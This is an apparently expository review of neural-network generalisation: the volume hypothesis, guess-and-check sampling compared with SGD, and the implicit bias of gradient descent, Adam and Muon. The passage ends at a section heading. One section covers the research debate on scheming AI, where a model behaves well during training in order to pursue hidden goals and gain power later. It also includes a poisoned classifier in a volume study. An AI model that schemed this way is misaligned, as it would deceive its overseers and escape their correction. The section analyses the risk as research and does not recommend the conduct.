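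The agreement also weakened when the data were noisy. With 20% of the training labels randomised, average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues explain that noise makes the volumes of the competing functions closer in size, so the details of training can affect the result more.

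The experiments treat two networks as the same if they agree on 100 familiar images, so differences on unusual inputs would not appear. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so a network of ordinary width may behave differently under true random sampling.

### Conflicting results from small and large training sets

Chiang and colleagues sampled networks of ordinary width directly. They reported that guess-and-check and SGD had similar test accuracy among networks with similar normalised training loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD.

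Chiang and colleagues drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny. SGD then almost stops, leaving some examples close to the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a whole layer of a ReLU network by a positive number does not change its classifications.

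Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method. The networks learned from 16 examples to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check's accuracy hardly changed.

They concluded that the best solutions take up only a small part of the volume and that SGD is biased towards them. Making the networks wider improved the results of SGD but left those of guess-and-check mostly unchanged, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser too. Making the networks deeper worsened the results of both methods in a similar way, so they attributed that effect to the architecture.

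These results are consistent with a large role for the architecture. Guess-and-check reaches 82.8% accuracy, 33 percentage points above chance, with only 16 examples and no optimiser. Standard SGD adds about 14 points. Peleg and Hein's experiment contradicts the claim that the optimiser hardly matters, but supports the claim that random solutions generalise much better than chance.

Studies with more data have favoured the volume hypothesis. They estimate volumes with methods from statistical physics, where the entropy of a state is the logarithm of the volume that produces it. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one such method to a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Among the networks that fit the data, those in the largest-volume states had very high test accuracy, and accuracy rose with depth.

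Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a range of classification and regression tasks. They treated the weights like particles in a molecular simulation and estimated the volume of weight space with each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the typical low-loss network did at least as well as one trained with carefully tuned SGD. They called this the "high-entropy advantage". In one of their examples, it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

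A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), found a difference between sampled and AdamW-trained networks that test accuracy had not revealed. It compared them on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW-trained ones fell to about 75%. On this task, AdamW appears to have led to an atypical and worse solution.

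### Counting networks without drawing them

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the studies on opposite sides had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used far more. Pakman and colleagues therefore varied the size of the training set, using 30, 300 and 600 examples from two ten-class datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

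Guess-and-check cannot handle 300 examples in ten classes, because random answers would fit them about once in $10^{300}$ attempts. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so a network with $N$ weights has exactly $2^N$ possible settings. The algorithm estimates $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings that classify $A$ training examples and $Q$ test examples correctly. It works as follows:

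1. Start from some network, set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every pair $(A,Q)$, and choose a factor $f = e \approx 2.718$.
2. Propose a new network by flipping a few weights (typically three to nine), and measure its scores, $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Move to the new network with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$. Otherwise stay at the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current scores by $f$, and add one to a count of visits to those scores.
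5. When the visits are spread almost evenly over all the scores, reset the counts, replace $f$ with its square root, and continue. Stop when $\log f$ has fallen to $2^{-17}$.

If the search moved at random, it would spend nearly all its time at the most common scores. Step 4 raises the estimate for those scores at every visit, and step 3 then makes further moves to them less likely. Suppose networks with 75% test accuracy are 1,000 times as common as networks with 85%. Once the estimates reflect this, the search accepts only one in 1,000 proposed moves from 85% to 75%. This exactly offsets the greater number of such proposals, so the search visits both scores equally often. Equal numbers of visits to each score therefore indicate that the estimates of $g$ have the right proportions.

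To see what random sampling would produce, Pakman and colleagues found the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example. The number of networks falls so steeply on either side of this accuracy that random sampling would almost certainly produce a network close to it. The researchers ran several searches in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the largest case took 645 hours.

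The experiment compared three convolutional networks: a base model with 75,958 weights, a deeper model with an extra convolutional layer, and a wider model with twice as many units in its hidden fully connected layer. For gradient descent, it used a technique that trains ordinary weights but uses only their signs to compute the output. The updates came from Adam, so the comparison is between random sampling and Adam rather than plain gradient descent. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with gradients computed on the whole training set.

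| Data and model | Random, 30 examples | Gradient, 30 | Random, 300 | Gradient, 300 | Random, 600 | Gradient, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
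| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 79.6 |

For the base model on MNIST, the advantage of gradient training fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the gap between gradient-trained networks and the typical solution narrows as the data rule out more of the alternatives. The peaks in their counts also narrowed with more data, so the networks that fit the training set were more similar in test accuracy.

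The trend is not uniform. For the deeper model on MNIST, the gap grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600, although gradient descent's results varied by 4 to 6 points between runs. When gradients were computed on small batches, the gap grew between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases. At 600 examples, gradient descent on the whole training set still led by 5 to 14 points in every case.

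The conclusion also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of errors. For the base model on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two MNIST models, but it fell for all three Fashion-MNIST models. The gap in percentage points must shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so the MNIST results are weaker evidence that the optimiser's advantage is disappearing than they first appear.

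Pakman and colleagues caution that they studied moderate-sized networks with binary weights rather than the continuous weights of ordinary networks. In their results, wider networks did better under random sampling in nearly every case, which disagrees with Peleg and Hein's findings. They attribute the disagreement to the particular networks and datasets.

### What theory predicts for wide and deep networks

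Mathematical work partly explains why random solutions can generalise. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) studied cases where a small network could have produced the training labels, but the sampled network is much larger. For each small network, a huge number of large ones compute the same function.

Suppose the small network has 10 units per layer and the large one has 1,000. Ten units in each layer of the large network can compute the same function as the small network if they receive no input from the other 990. This requires particular values for the roughly 10,000 weights leading into the ten units. The other 990,000 weights in the layer can take any values because they don't affect the network's output. A function that needs more units leaves fewer weights free, so it occupies a smaller volume of weight space.

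Buzaglo and colleagues' main argument assumed that each weight takes one of a limited set of values. With continuous weights, the chance of drawing exactly the right 10,000 values is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, showed that slightly wrong values are good enough if the small network's output is not too sensitive to them. Let the small network have width $w$ and depth $d$, and the large one width $W$ and depth $D$. With $n$ training examples, the share of new inputs on which a random fitting network is noticeably wrong is, with high probability, at most about

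$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to constants and logarithms. The large network has about $W^2D$ weights, so doubling its width quadruples the number of weights but only doubles this bound.

The bound becomes much weaker when some labels are wrong. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are corrupted, the bound on the error is roughly $W\varepsilon$ for a suitably deep network of width $W$. Ignoring constants, a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels give a bound of 10, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theory also does not compare random sampling with gradient descent, which may do much better than the bound.

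*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that gradient descent does have an advantage in one setting. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The matrix has low rank, which means it can be built from a few patterns of rows and columns. The network's estimate is a product of weight matrices, $W_d \cdots W_2W_1$, in some versions with a nonlinear function between them.

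In the experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and rank one, and there were 15 measurements. The measurements fix 15 combinations of the entries and leave ten undetermined. A method can get those ten right only if it favours low-rank matrices.

When the weight matrices are very wide, the entries of their random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the 15 measured combinations give no information about the other ten. Alexander and colleagues proved that, as width grows, guess-and-check therefore becomes no better than drawing one network at random and ignoring the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in linear, two-layer networks, so the optimiser is necessary for these networks.

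Depth has the opposite effect. As more random matrices are multiplied, the largest singular value of the product outgrows the others, so the product comes close to rank one. Almost every deep random network therefore has the structure the task requires. For a linear network of depth $d$ and a rank-one target, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check's chance of failure falls in proportion to $1/d$.

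The result on width is consistent with Madhow and Wang's bound, which also grows with width and eventually becomes useless if the amount of data stays fixed. Alexander and colleagues' theorem on width covers linear and tanh networks but not ReLU networks, and their theorem on depth uses a different prior, which rescales the weights. Their result nevertheless rules out a volume hypothesis that holds for every architecture.

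### From counting solutions to predicting goals

A debate about the safety of advanced AI depends on the same distinction between the number of functions and their volume. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether a model might behave well during training only to gain power later. A counting argument gives one reason to expect this. A model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well in training, because this would protect its ability to pursue the goal afterwards. Many more goals would therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, and both kinds would fit the training data equally well. If training picks one of these goals more or less at random, the model will probably be a schemer.

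Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot generalise, because far more of the functions that fit a training set fail on new data than succeed. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, a simple count of functions suggests that a network that fits the training digits should get about half of the test digits wrong, but the trained networks got fewer than 2% wrong.

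This reply refutes a counting argument that gives every function equal weight, but the argument could still be made by weighting each function by its volume. Suppose 1,000 scheming functions and one honest function fit the training data. If all have equal volume, random sampling gives the honest function about 0.1% of the time. If the honest function has 10,000 times the volume of each scheming one, sampling gives it about 91% of the time. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the volumes, and the experiments on digits and clothing images do not measure them for anything like a goal. Simplicity does not settle the question either, because researchers disagree about whether a schemer or an honest model has the shorter description.

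Volume is also a poor guide if the result depends heavily on the course of training. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, calls this path dependence in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). If path dependence is low, different training runs produce much the same kind of model, and we can ask which kind is simplest or has the most volume. If it is high, we have to ask what the network learns first and how that affects what it learns next. Hubinger thought deception was a serious possibility in either case.

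Random sampling of weights follows no training path, so a close match between its results and those of training is evidence of low path dependence. Mingard and colleagues found such a match for familiar digits with clean labels, but it largely disappeared when they randomised some of the labels. Peleg and Hein found that the starting weights alone had a large effect. D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests had already shown that changing only the random seed can alter behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Low path dependence on ordinary test data therefore does not justify assuming it for behaviour that appears only in unusual situations, which is where a schemer would differ from an honest model.

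*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a way to estimate the volume of the region in weight space around a trained network where its outputs stay nearly the same. The method measures how far the weights can move in many random directions before the network's output probabilities change by more than a small amount, then combines these distances into a volume estimate. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the paper estimates that a random draw from the distribution used to initialise the weights would land in this region about once in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ attempts.

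Such estimates are very uncertain. For a network with $N$ weights, each direction contributes to the volume in proportion to the $N$th power of how far the region extends that way. With 3.4 million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another contributes about $10^{14{,}700}$ times as much. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by using Adam's running average of squared gradients to sample flat directions more often. This raised their estimates considerably, but they do not know how far the estimates still fall below the true volume.

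They then compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit the same training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This is closer to the safety question than a comparison of test accuracy, because both networks fit the training data but differ on other images. However, the poisoned network did badly on those images because an extra term in its loss rewarded errors there, while a schemer, according to the counting argument, would need no such term.

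Scherlis and Belrose reject the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, that training draws weights exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They calculate that even in a simple bowl-shaped region, gradient descent concentrates the weights faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so the resulting distribution differs from the posterior. They prefer a weaker version, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of the larger basin around it. They also suggest that Adam may generalise worse than SGD because its rescaled steps partly cancel the architecture's bias towards simple functions, but they did not test this.

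Scherlis and Belrose's method measures one region of weight space at a time, but the same behaviour may occur in many separate regions. The volumes around one honest network and one scheming network would therefore not give the total volume of either behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would come close to the probability that training produces the behaviour, and would include any effect of the path training takes.

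## How the update rule selects among solutions

When weights are sampled at random, the chance of finding a solution depends only on the volume of weight space it occupies. An update rule can make training more likely to reach one small region than another of equal volume, and in simple models one can calculate exactly which solution each rule leads to.

### One training example, three solutions

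Take again the linear model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit it perfectly. Suppose three rules start from zero and take small steps:

- Gradient descent moves $w_2$ twice as far as $w_1$, as before.
- Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, looks only at the sign of each gradient and moves both weights equally.
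- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, here $w_2$.

| Rule | Weights reached | Prediction at (1, 0) | Euclidean length | Largest weight | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1 | **2.24** | 2 | 3 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 | 2.36 | **1.67** | 3.33 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

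The bold figures are the smallest possible for any exact fit. Each rule reached the shortest solution under a different measure of length.

The update rule can select among solutions only when more than one fits the data. A second training example, with inputs 1 and 0 and target 1, would force $w_1 = 1$ and therefore $w_2 = 2$. All three rules would then end at (1, 2) if they fit the data.

### Steepest descent under different measures of length

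All three rules answer the same question: which step of a given length reduces the loss fastest? In symbols, the step direction is

$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\lVert v\rVert \le 1}\ \langle \nabla L(w), v\rangle$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a norm, meaning a measure of length. This is steepest descent, and the answer depends on the norm. At the start of the example, the loss falls twice as fast along $w_2$ as along $w_1$. Under the Euclidean norm, the best direction is (1, 2). Under the max norm, which counts only the largest change to any weight, moving the second weight as far as the first costs nothing extra, so the best direction is (1, 1). Under the sum norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the whole allowance should go to $w_2$, where it does most good.

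Muon fits the same scheme if the length of a matrix is its largest singular value, known as the spectral norm. The best step then has all its singular values equal to one. Suppose the negative gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Gradient descent moves the weights along this matrix. Sign descent adds the same amount to all four weights. Muon sets both of the matrix's singular values, 3 and 1, to 1. The result is the identity matrix, so Muon changes only the diagonal weights.

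With one training example, each update rule finds exactly the solution that is shortest by its own measure of length. The gradient is always a multiple of the example's input, so every step points in the same direction. That direction changes the prediction the most per unit of length, so the steps reach the target over the shortest distance.

With several examples, the gradient is a combination of their inputs, and the proportions change as some errors shrink faster than others. If gradient descent starts with the weights at zero, they still remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one such combination fits the data, and it is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that momentum, random batches and the step size do not change this result, as long as training converges.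 From any other start, plain gradient descent finds the exact fit nearest to where it began.

This guarantee does not hold for other norms with squared loss. Gunasekar and colleagues trained a model with three weights on two examples, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) and targets 1 and 10, using steepest descent under a norm between the sum norm and the Euclidean norm. The endpoint depended on the step size, and even with vanishingly small steps it was not the solution with the smallest norm.

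On these data, sign descent does not find its shortest solution, the one with the smallest maximum absolute weight. With tiny steps from zero, it ends at about (0.33, 4.83, −4.17), although (1, 4.5, −4.5) also fits and has a smaller maximum. The endpoint happens to be the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, so sign descent and gradient descent reach the same solution here by different rules. Coordinate descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, (0, 5, −4), which is its shortest solution, but it can fail to do so on other datasets.

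Mirror descent, another family of rules, has a firmer guarantee. It transforms the weights, takes a gradient step on the transformed values and transforms the result back. One version multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. On the single example above, starting from (1, 1), this version ends at about (1.35, 1.82), while gradient descent ends at (1.4, 1.8). Gunasekar and colleagues proved that whenever mirror descent reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting point, under a measure of distance that comes from the transformation. The result holds for any number of examples and any step sizes.

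### Classification and the margin

In classification with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a linear model computes a score $\langle w, x\rangle$ and predicts its sign. The usual logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle})$, is above zero even when the score is large and has the correct sign. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly, scaling up those weights always lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights grow without limit during training. The predictions depend only on the direction of the weights.

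The margin of a classifier is its lowest score for the correct class on any training example, relative to the length of its weights:

$$\gamma(w) = \min_n \frac{y_n\langle w, x_n\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The direction of largest margin can depend on the norm. If the only training example is (1, 2), with label 1, the best directions are (1, 2) for the Euclidean norm, (1, 1) for the max norm and (0, 1) for the sum norm, as in the regression example. For the new input (3, −2), the direction (1, 2) gives a score of −1 and (1, 1) gives a score of 1, so they predict opposite classes.

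Two examples fixed both weights in regression, but in classification more data narrow the choice of weights without ever removing it. Each example requires only that its score have the right sign, so a slightly rotated version of any separating direction still separates the data.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. Their theorem requires linearly separable data, a sufficiently small fixed step size and a loss that falls off exponentially, as the logistic loss does. The start does not matter. After $t$ steps the weights are

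$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction of largest margin and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset.

This result arises because an example with score $s$ for its correct class contributes a gradient roughly proportional to $e^{-s}$. An example with a score of 10 therefore affects the weights about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. Eventually only the examples closest to the decision boundary affect the direction of the weights, and the boundary moves until it is as far from them as possible.

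The distance from the final direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The training loss falls much faster, roughly as $1/t$, and may appear to have levelled off long before the direction has settled.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, though their theorem does not cover such networks. From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. Validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because growing weights make the network more confident in its remaining wrong predictions. Someone who watched only the validation loss would have stopped training while validation error was still falling slightly.

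Gunasekar and colleagues extended the theorem to steepest descent under any norm. With the exponential loss and small enough steps, each rule reaches the largest margin under its own norm, regardless of its starting weights. This result is much cleaner than the one for squared loss because the weights keep growing without limit, so the effect of early training eventually becomes negligible.

### Adam, spectral descent and Muon

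Adam divides a running average of the gradient, $m_t$, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, $v_t$, so it is not exactly steepest descent. Soudry and colleagues had already found a small dataset on which Adam did not reach the largest Euclidean margin after two million epochs. In 2024 Chenyang Zhang, Zou and Cao found that Adam instead reaches the largest margin under the max norm, as sign descent does. When the gradient changes slowly compared with the averaging, $m_t$ is close to the gradient and $\sqrt{v_t}$ is close to its absolute value, so their ratio is close to plus or minus one.

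The proof covers a linear model with two classes and separable data. It also assumes that the step size decays slowly towards zero, that no entry of the first gradient is zero, and that Adam runs without $\epsilon$, the tiny constant in the denominator of its update.

In *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) extended this to more than two classes. The weights of such a classifier form a matrix with one row per class, and the margin is the smallest amount by which the correct class outscores any other. They proved that sign descent and Adam maximise this margin under the max norm, and that spectral descent, which is Muon without momentum, maximises it under the spectral norm.

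These rules also approach their largest margin faster than plain gradient descent, because their steps do not become tiny when the gradient does. The upper bound on the remaining gap shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/2}$ for sign and spectral descent and as $t^{-1/3}$ for Adam, where $t$ is the number of steps.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, credit Fan and colleagues with the same result for Muon and extend both results from linear models to smooth homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. For example, $a\max(wx,0)^2$ becomes eight times larger when both $a$ and $w$ double, so $L=3$. The smoothness condition excludes ordinary ReLU units, which have a sharp corner, but allows the squared ReLU in this example.

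For such networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam and Muon approach a stationary point of the margin problem, where no small change of direction improves the margin to first order. This is a weaker result than convergence to the largest margin, because a network can have several such points and the starting weights may determine which one training approaches. The theorem assumes that the direction of the weights converges and that the step size decays at a suitable rate.

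The relevant norm for Adam is the largest absolute weight in the whole network. For Muon it is the largest singular value in any of the weight matrices. Gronich and Vardi also cover the usual practice of combining the two. If $W_1,\dots,W_K$ are the matrices that Muon trains and $u$ the weights that Adam trains, the norm is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\eta_{\text{Adam}}}{\eta_{\text{Muon}}}\ \max_k \lVert W_k\rVert_{\text{spectral}},\ \ \max_j |u_j|\right\}$$

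If Adam's step size is a tenth of Muon's, a singular value of 10 in the matrices Muon trains counts as much as a weight of 1 in the parameters Adam trains. The ratio of the step sizes therefore affects which solution the pair favours, as well as how quickly each part learns.

Gronich and Vardi tested the theory by training networks with one hidden layer to separate odd from even digits, using 2,048 MNIST images and ten random seeds. They stopped when the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent with normalised steps achieved the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum achieved the largest max-norm margins, and Muon achieved the largest spectral margin. Ordinary ReLU networks showed the same ordering, although the proof doesn't cover them. An extra condition would have extended the proof to these networks, but it appeared to fail in the experiment.

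A bias toward certain weights can favour different functions when the architecture changes. Gradient descent on a single matrix $W$, with squared loss and a start at zero, finds the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). If $W$ is instead written as a product $UV^\top$ and gradient descent trains $U$ and $V$, it often ends near the fit with the smallest sum of singular values, which tends to have low rank. Gunasekar and colleagues report this result for squared loss when the starting weights and the steps are very small. Both models can represent the same functions and use the same update rule, and they differ only in how the weights enter the model.

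### What weight decay adds

The margin theorems describe weights that grow forever, which weight decay prevents. Write the update as $\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\theta_t - \eta u_t$, where $u_t$ is the step that the optimiser proposes. After enough steps for the starting weights to fade away,

$$\theta_t \approx -\sum_{k\ge 0} \eta(1-\eta\lambda)^k\, u_{t-1-k}$$

The coefficients add up to $1/\lambda$, so apart from the sign, the weights are $1/\lambda$ times a weighted average of past steps. In sign descent, every entry of $u_t$ is 1 or −1, so no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. In Muon with exact orthogonalisation, the largest singular value of every step is 1. Averaging such matrices cannot produce a singular value above 1, so the singular values of each weight matrix cannot exceed $1/\lambda$. Plain gradient descent has no such limit, because its steps grow with the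 gradient.

AdamW needs a more careful argument because a single Adam step can exceed one when the gradient suddenly grows. If AdamW converges, it reaches a stationary point of the loss among weights within the same limit as for sign descent. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.1$, that limit is 10. Zhang and colleagues, who rely on these limits to study paths between AdamW and Muon solutions, credit the theorem for AdamW to Xie and Li (2024) and the one for Muon to Chen and colleagues (2025).

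The limit alone may rule out very little. In the opening example, $\lambda = 0.1$ permits all three solutions in the table. $\lambda$ must rise to 0.6 before only one exact fit, (1.67, 1.67), remains, and above 0.6 sign descent cannot fit the example at all.

Weight decay can still determine the outcome when the limit is loose. Suppose sign descent with $\lambda = 0.1$ starts at (1, 2), which already fits the data. At first, decay shrinks $w_2$ twice as fast as $w_1$ because $w_2$ is twice as large, but the steps that restore the fit change both weights by the same amount. With tiny steps, the weights move along the line of exact fits until they are equal, at (1.67, 1.67). Without weight decay, they would have stayed at (1, 2), where the gradient is zero.

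### When the bias weakens or changes

Small implementation details can reverse these results in the long run. Adam's $\epsilon$ is typically $10^{-8}$, which is negligible early in training. If two weights have steady gradients of 0.001 and 0.01, Adam moves both at almost exactly the same speed. If the gradients shrink to $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-9}$, $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator, and the second weight moves about nine times as fast as the first. Adam then behaves almost like gradient descent with a very large step size.

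According to the theory summarised in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam trained on separable linear data converges to the solution with the largest Euclidean margin when $\epsilon$ is fixed and positive, and to the one with the largest max-norm margin when $\epsilon$ is absent. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, Adam with a positive $\epsilon$ first approached the max-norm solution and later turned towards the Euclidean one. They judged that with the usual tiny $\epsilon$, the second phase would begin only after unrealistically long training.

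AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, divides the gradient by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, whereas Adam uses a recent average. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that this sum stays finite on separable data, so the early gradients never lose their influence. AdaGrad's final direction, if it has one, therefore depends on its starting point and step size, and no single norm describes it. Computing each Adam update from a single example can also shift Adam's bias, in an extreme case to maximising the Euclidean margin.

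For Muon, the question is how accurately it equalises singular values. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, point out that the spectral-margin theorems assume exact orthogonalisation, whereas practical Muon does the following:

1. It divides the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant, $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$.
2. It applies the polynomial $p(s) = 3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5$ to every singular value $s$, five times in a row.

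For very small $s$, the polynomial multiplies by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply by about 485, enough to bring a singular value of 0.01 close to one. But when the gradient is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the first step no longer scales it up to a normal size. If the gradient's norm is $10^{-11}$, its singular values are at most 0.0001 after the first step and at most about 0.05 after the second step. Their proportions hardly change, so the update points almost exactly along the gradient.

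Wu and colleagues proved that on separable linear data, practical Muon converges to the solution with the largest Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. Their simplest test has one training example, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent makes the first diagonal weight twice the second, while idealised Muon makes them equal. Over half a million updates with a step size of 0.05, practical Muon approached gradient descent's ratio of 2, sooner when $\varepsilon$ was larger.

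Removing $\varepsilon$ does not restore the spectral bias. In this example the ratio stays at about 0.62, so the direction with the weaker gradient ends up with the larger weight. This happens because the standard polynomial keeps moving singular values between roughly 0.7 and 1.2 instead of bringing them to one. Under a gentler cubic polynomial, $\frac32 s - \frac12 s^3$, they do converge to one. Wu and colleagues proved that this polynomial recovers the spectral margin if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of training time. Their schedule would require 63 rounds per update after 300,000 updates, compared with the usual five.

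This result concerns a very late stage of training, when gradients have become very small. For the logistic loss, the proof without momentum requires a step size of at most $4\varepsilon/(485R^2)$, where $R$ is the length of the longest input. With the default $\varepsilon$ and inputs of length one, that is about $8\times10^{-10}$. The exponential loss allows steps of up to about 0.001. Wu and colleagues' experiments show the same behaviour at much larger step sizes, but only on small linear problems with full-batch gradients. The result undermines the claim that Muon's final direction must maximise the spectral margin, but it has little bearing on a language model whose gradients never become that small.

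### From the theorems to real training runs

A large network can often fit every label in a clean set of images, so separability is a reasonable assumption there. The assumption fails for language-model pretraining because the same words can continue in several ways. No set of weights can make every next word in a large body of text almost certain. Without separability, the weights need not grow forever, and theorems about their eventual direction do not apply.

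Each step of sign descent or idealised Muon is steepest descent under some norm, from the first update and whether or not the data are separable. The same is approximately true of Adam. The norm might therefore leave some trace in ordinary trained models. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in singular values between AdamW and Muon models, which is consistent with this, but it is a correlation in one kind of model, and the margin theorems do not predict it.

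Even where the theorems apply exactly, they don't predict which optimiser will do better on new data, a point *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) makes about implicit-bias results in general. In the opening example, if the true rule is $2.5x_2$, coordinate descent has found it from a single training example, and the other two rules give the wrong output for the input (1, 0). If the true rule is $x_1 + 2x_2$, gradient descent has found it instead.

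## How step size, noise and starting point affect the solution

The same update rule can reach different solutions depending on the step size, the batch size or the scale of the starting weights. Any comparison between Adam and SGD therefore also depends on the settings chosen for each.

### Why large steps rule out sharp minima

Near a minimum at $w^*$, a smooth loss with one weight looks like a parabola, $\frac{a}{2}(w-w^*)^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. The gradient is $a(w-w^*)$, so a step of gradient descent gives

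$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (1-\eta a)(w_t - w^*)$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if $1-\eta a$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $a < 2/\eta$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the curvature $a$ must be below 20. At a curvature of 15, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. At a curvature of 25, each step overshoots and lands 1.5 times as far away as before. Gradient descent cannot settle at such a minimum unless it lands exactly on it.

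With many weights, the limit applies to the direction in which the loss curves most. The curvature in that direction is called the sharpness, and it equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). A minimum is called sharp if its sharpness is high and flat if it is low.

In a linear model with squared loss, every exact fit has the same sharpness, so this limit determines only whether training converges. In a nonlinear model, it can also restrict which function the model learns. For example, a model that predicts $ux_1 + v^2x_2$ fits a single training example with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 9 whenever $u + v^2 = 9$. With half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness at such a fit is $1 + 4v^2$. The fit $u=0$, $v=3$ has a sharpness of 37, which is below the limit of 40 for a step size of 0.05 but above the limit of 20 for a step size of 0.1.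 The larger step size allows only fits with $v^2$ below 4.75. For the new input (1, 0), those fits all predict more than 4.25, while the excluded fit predicts 0.

### The edge of stability

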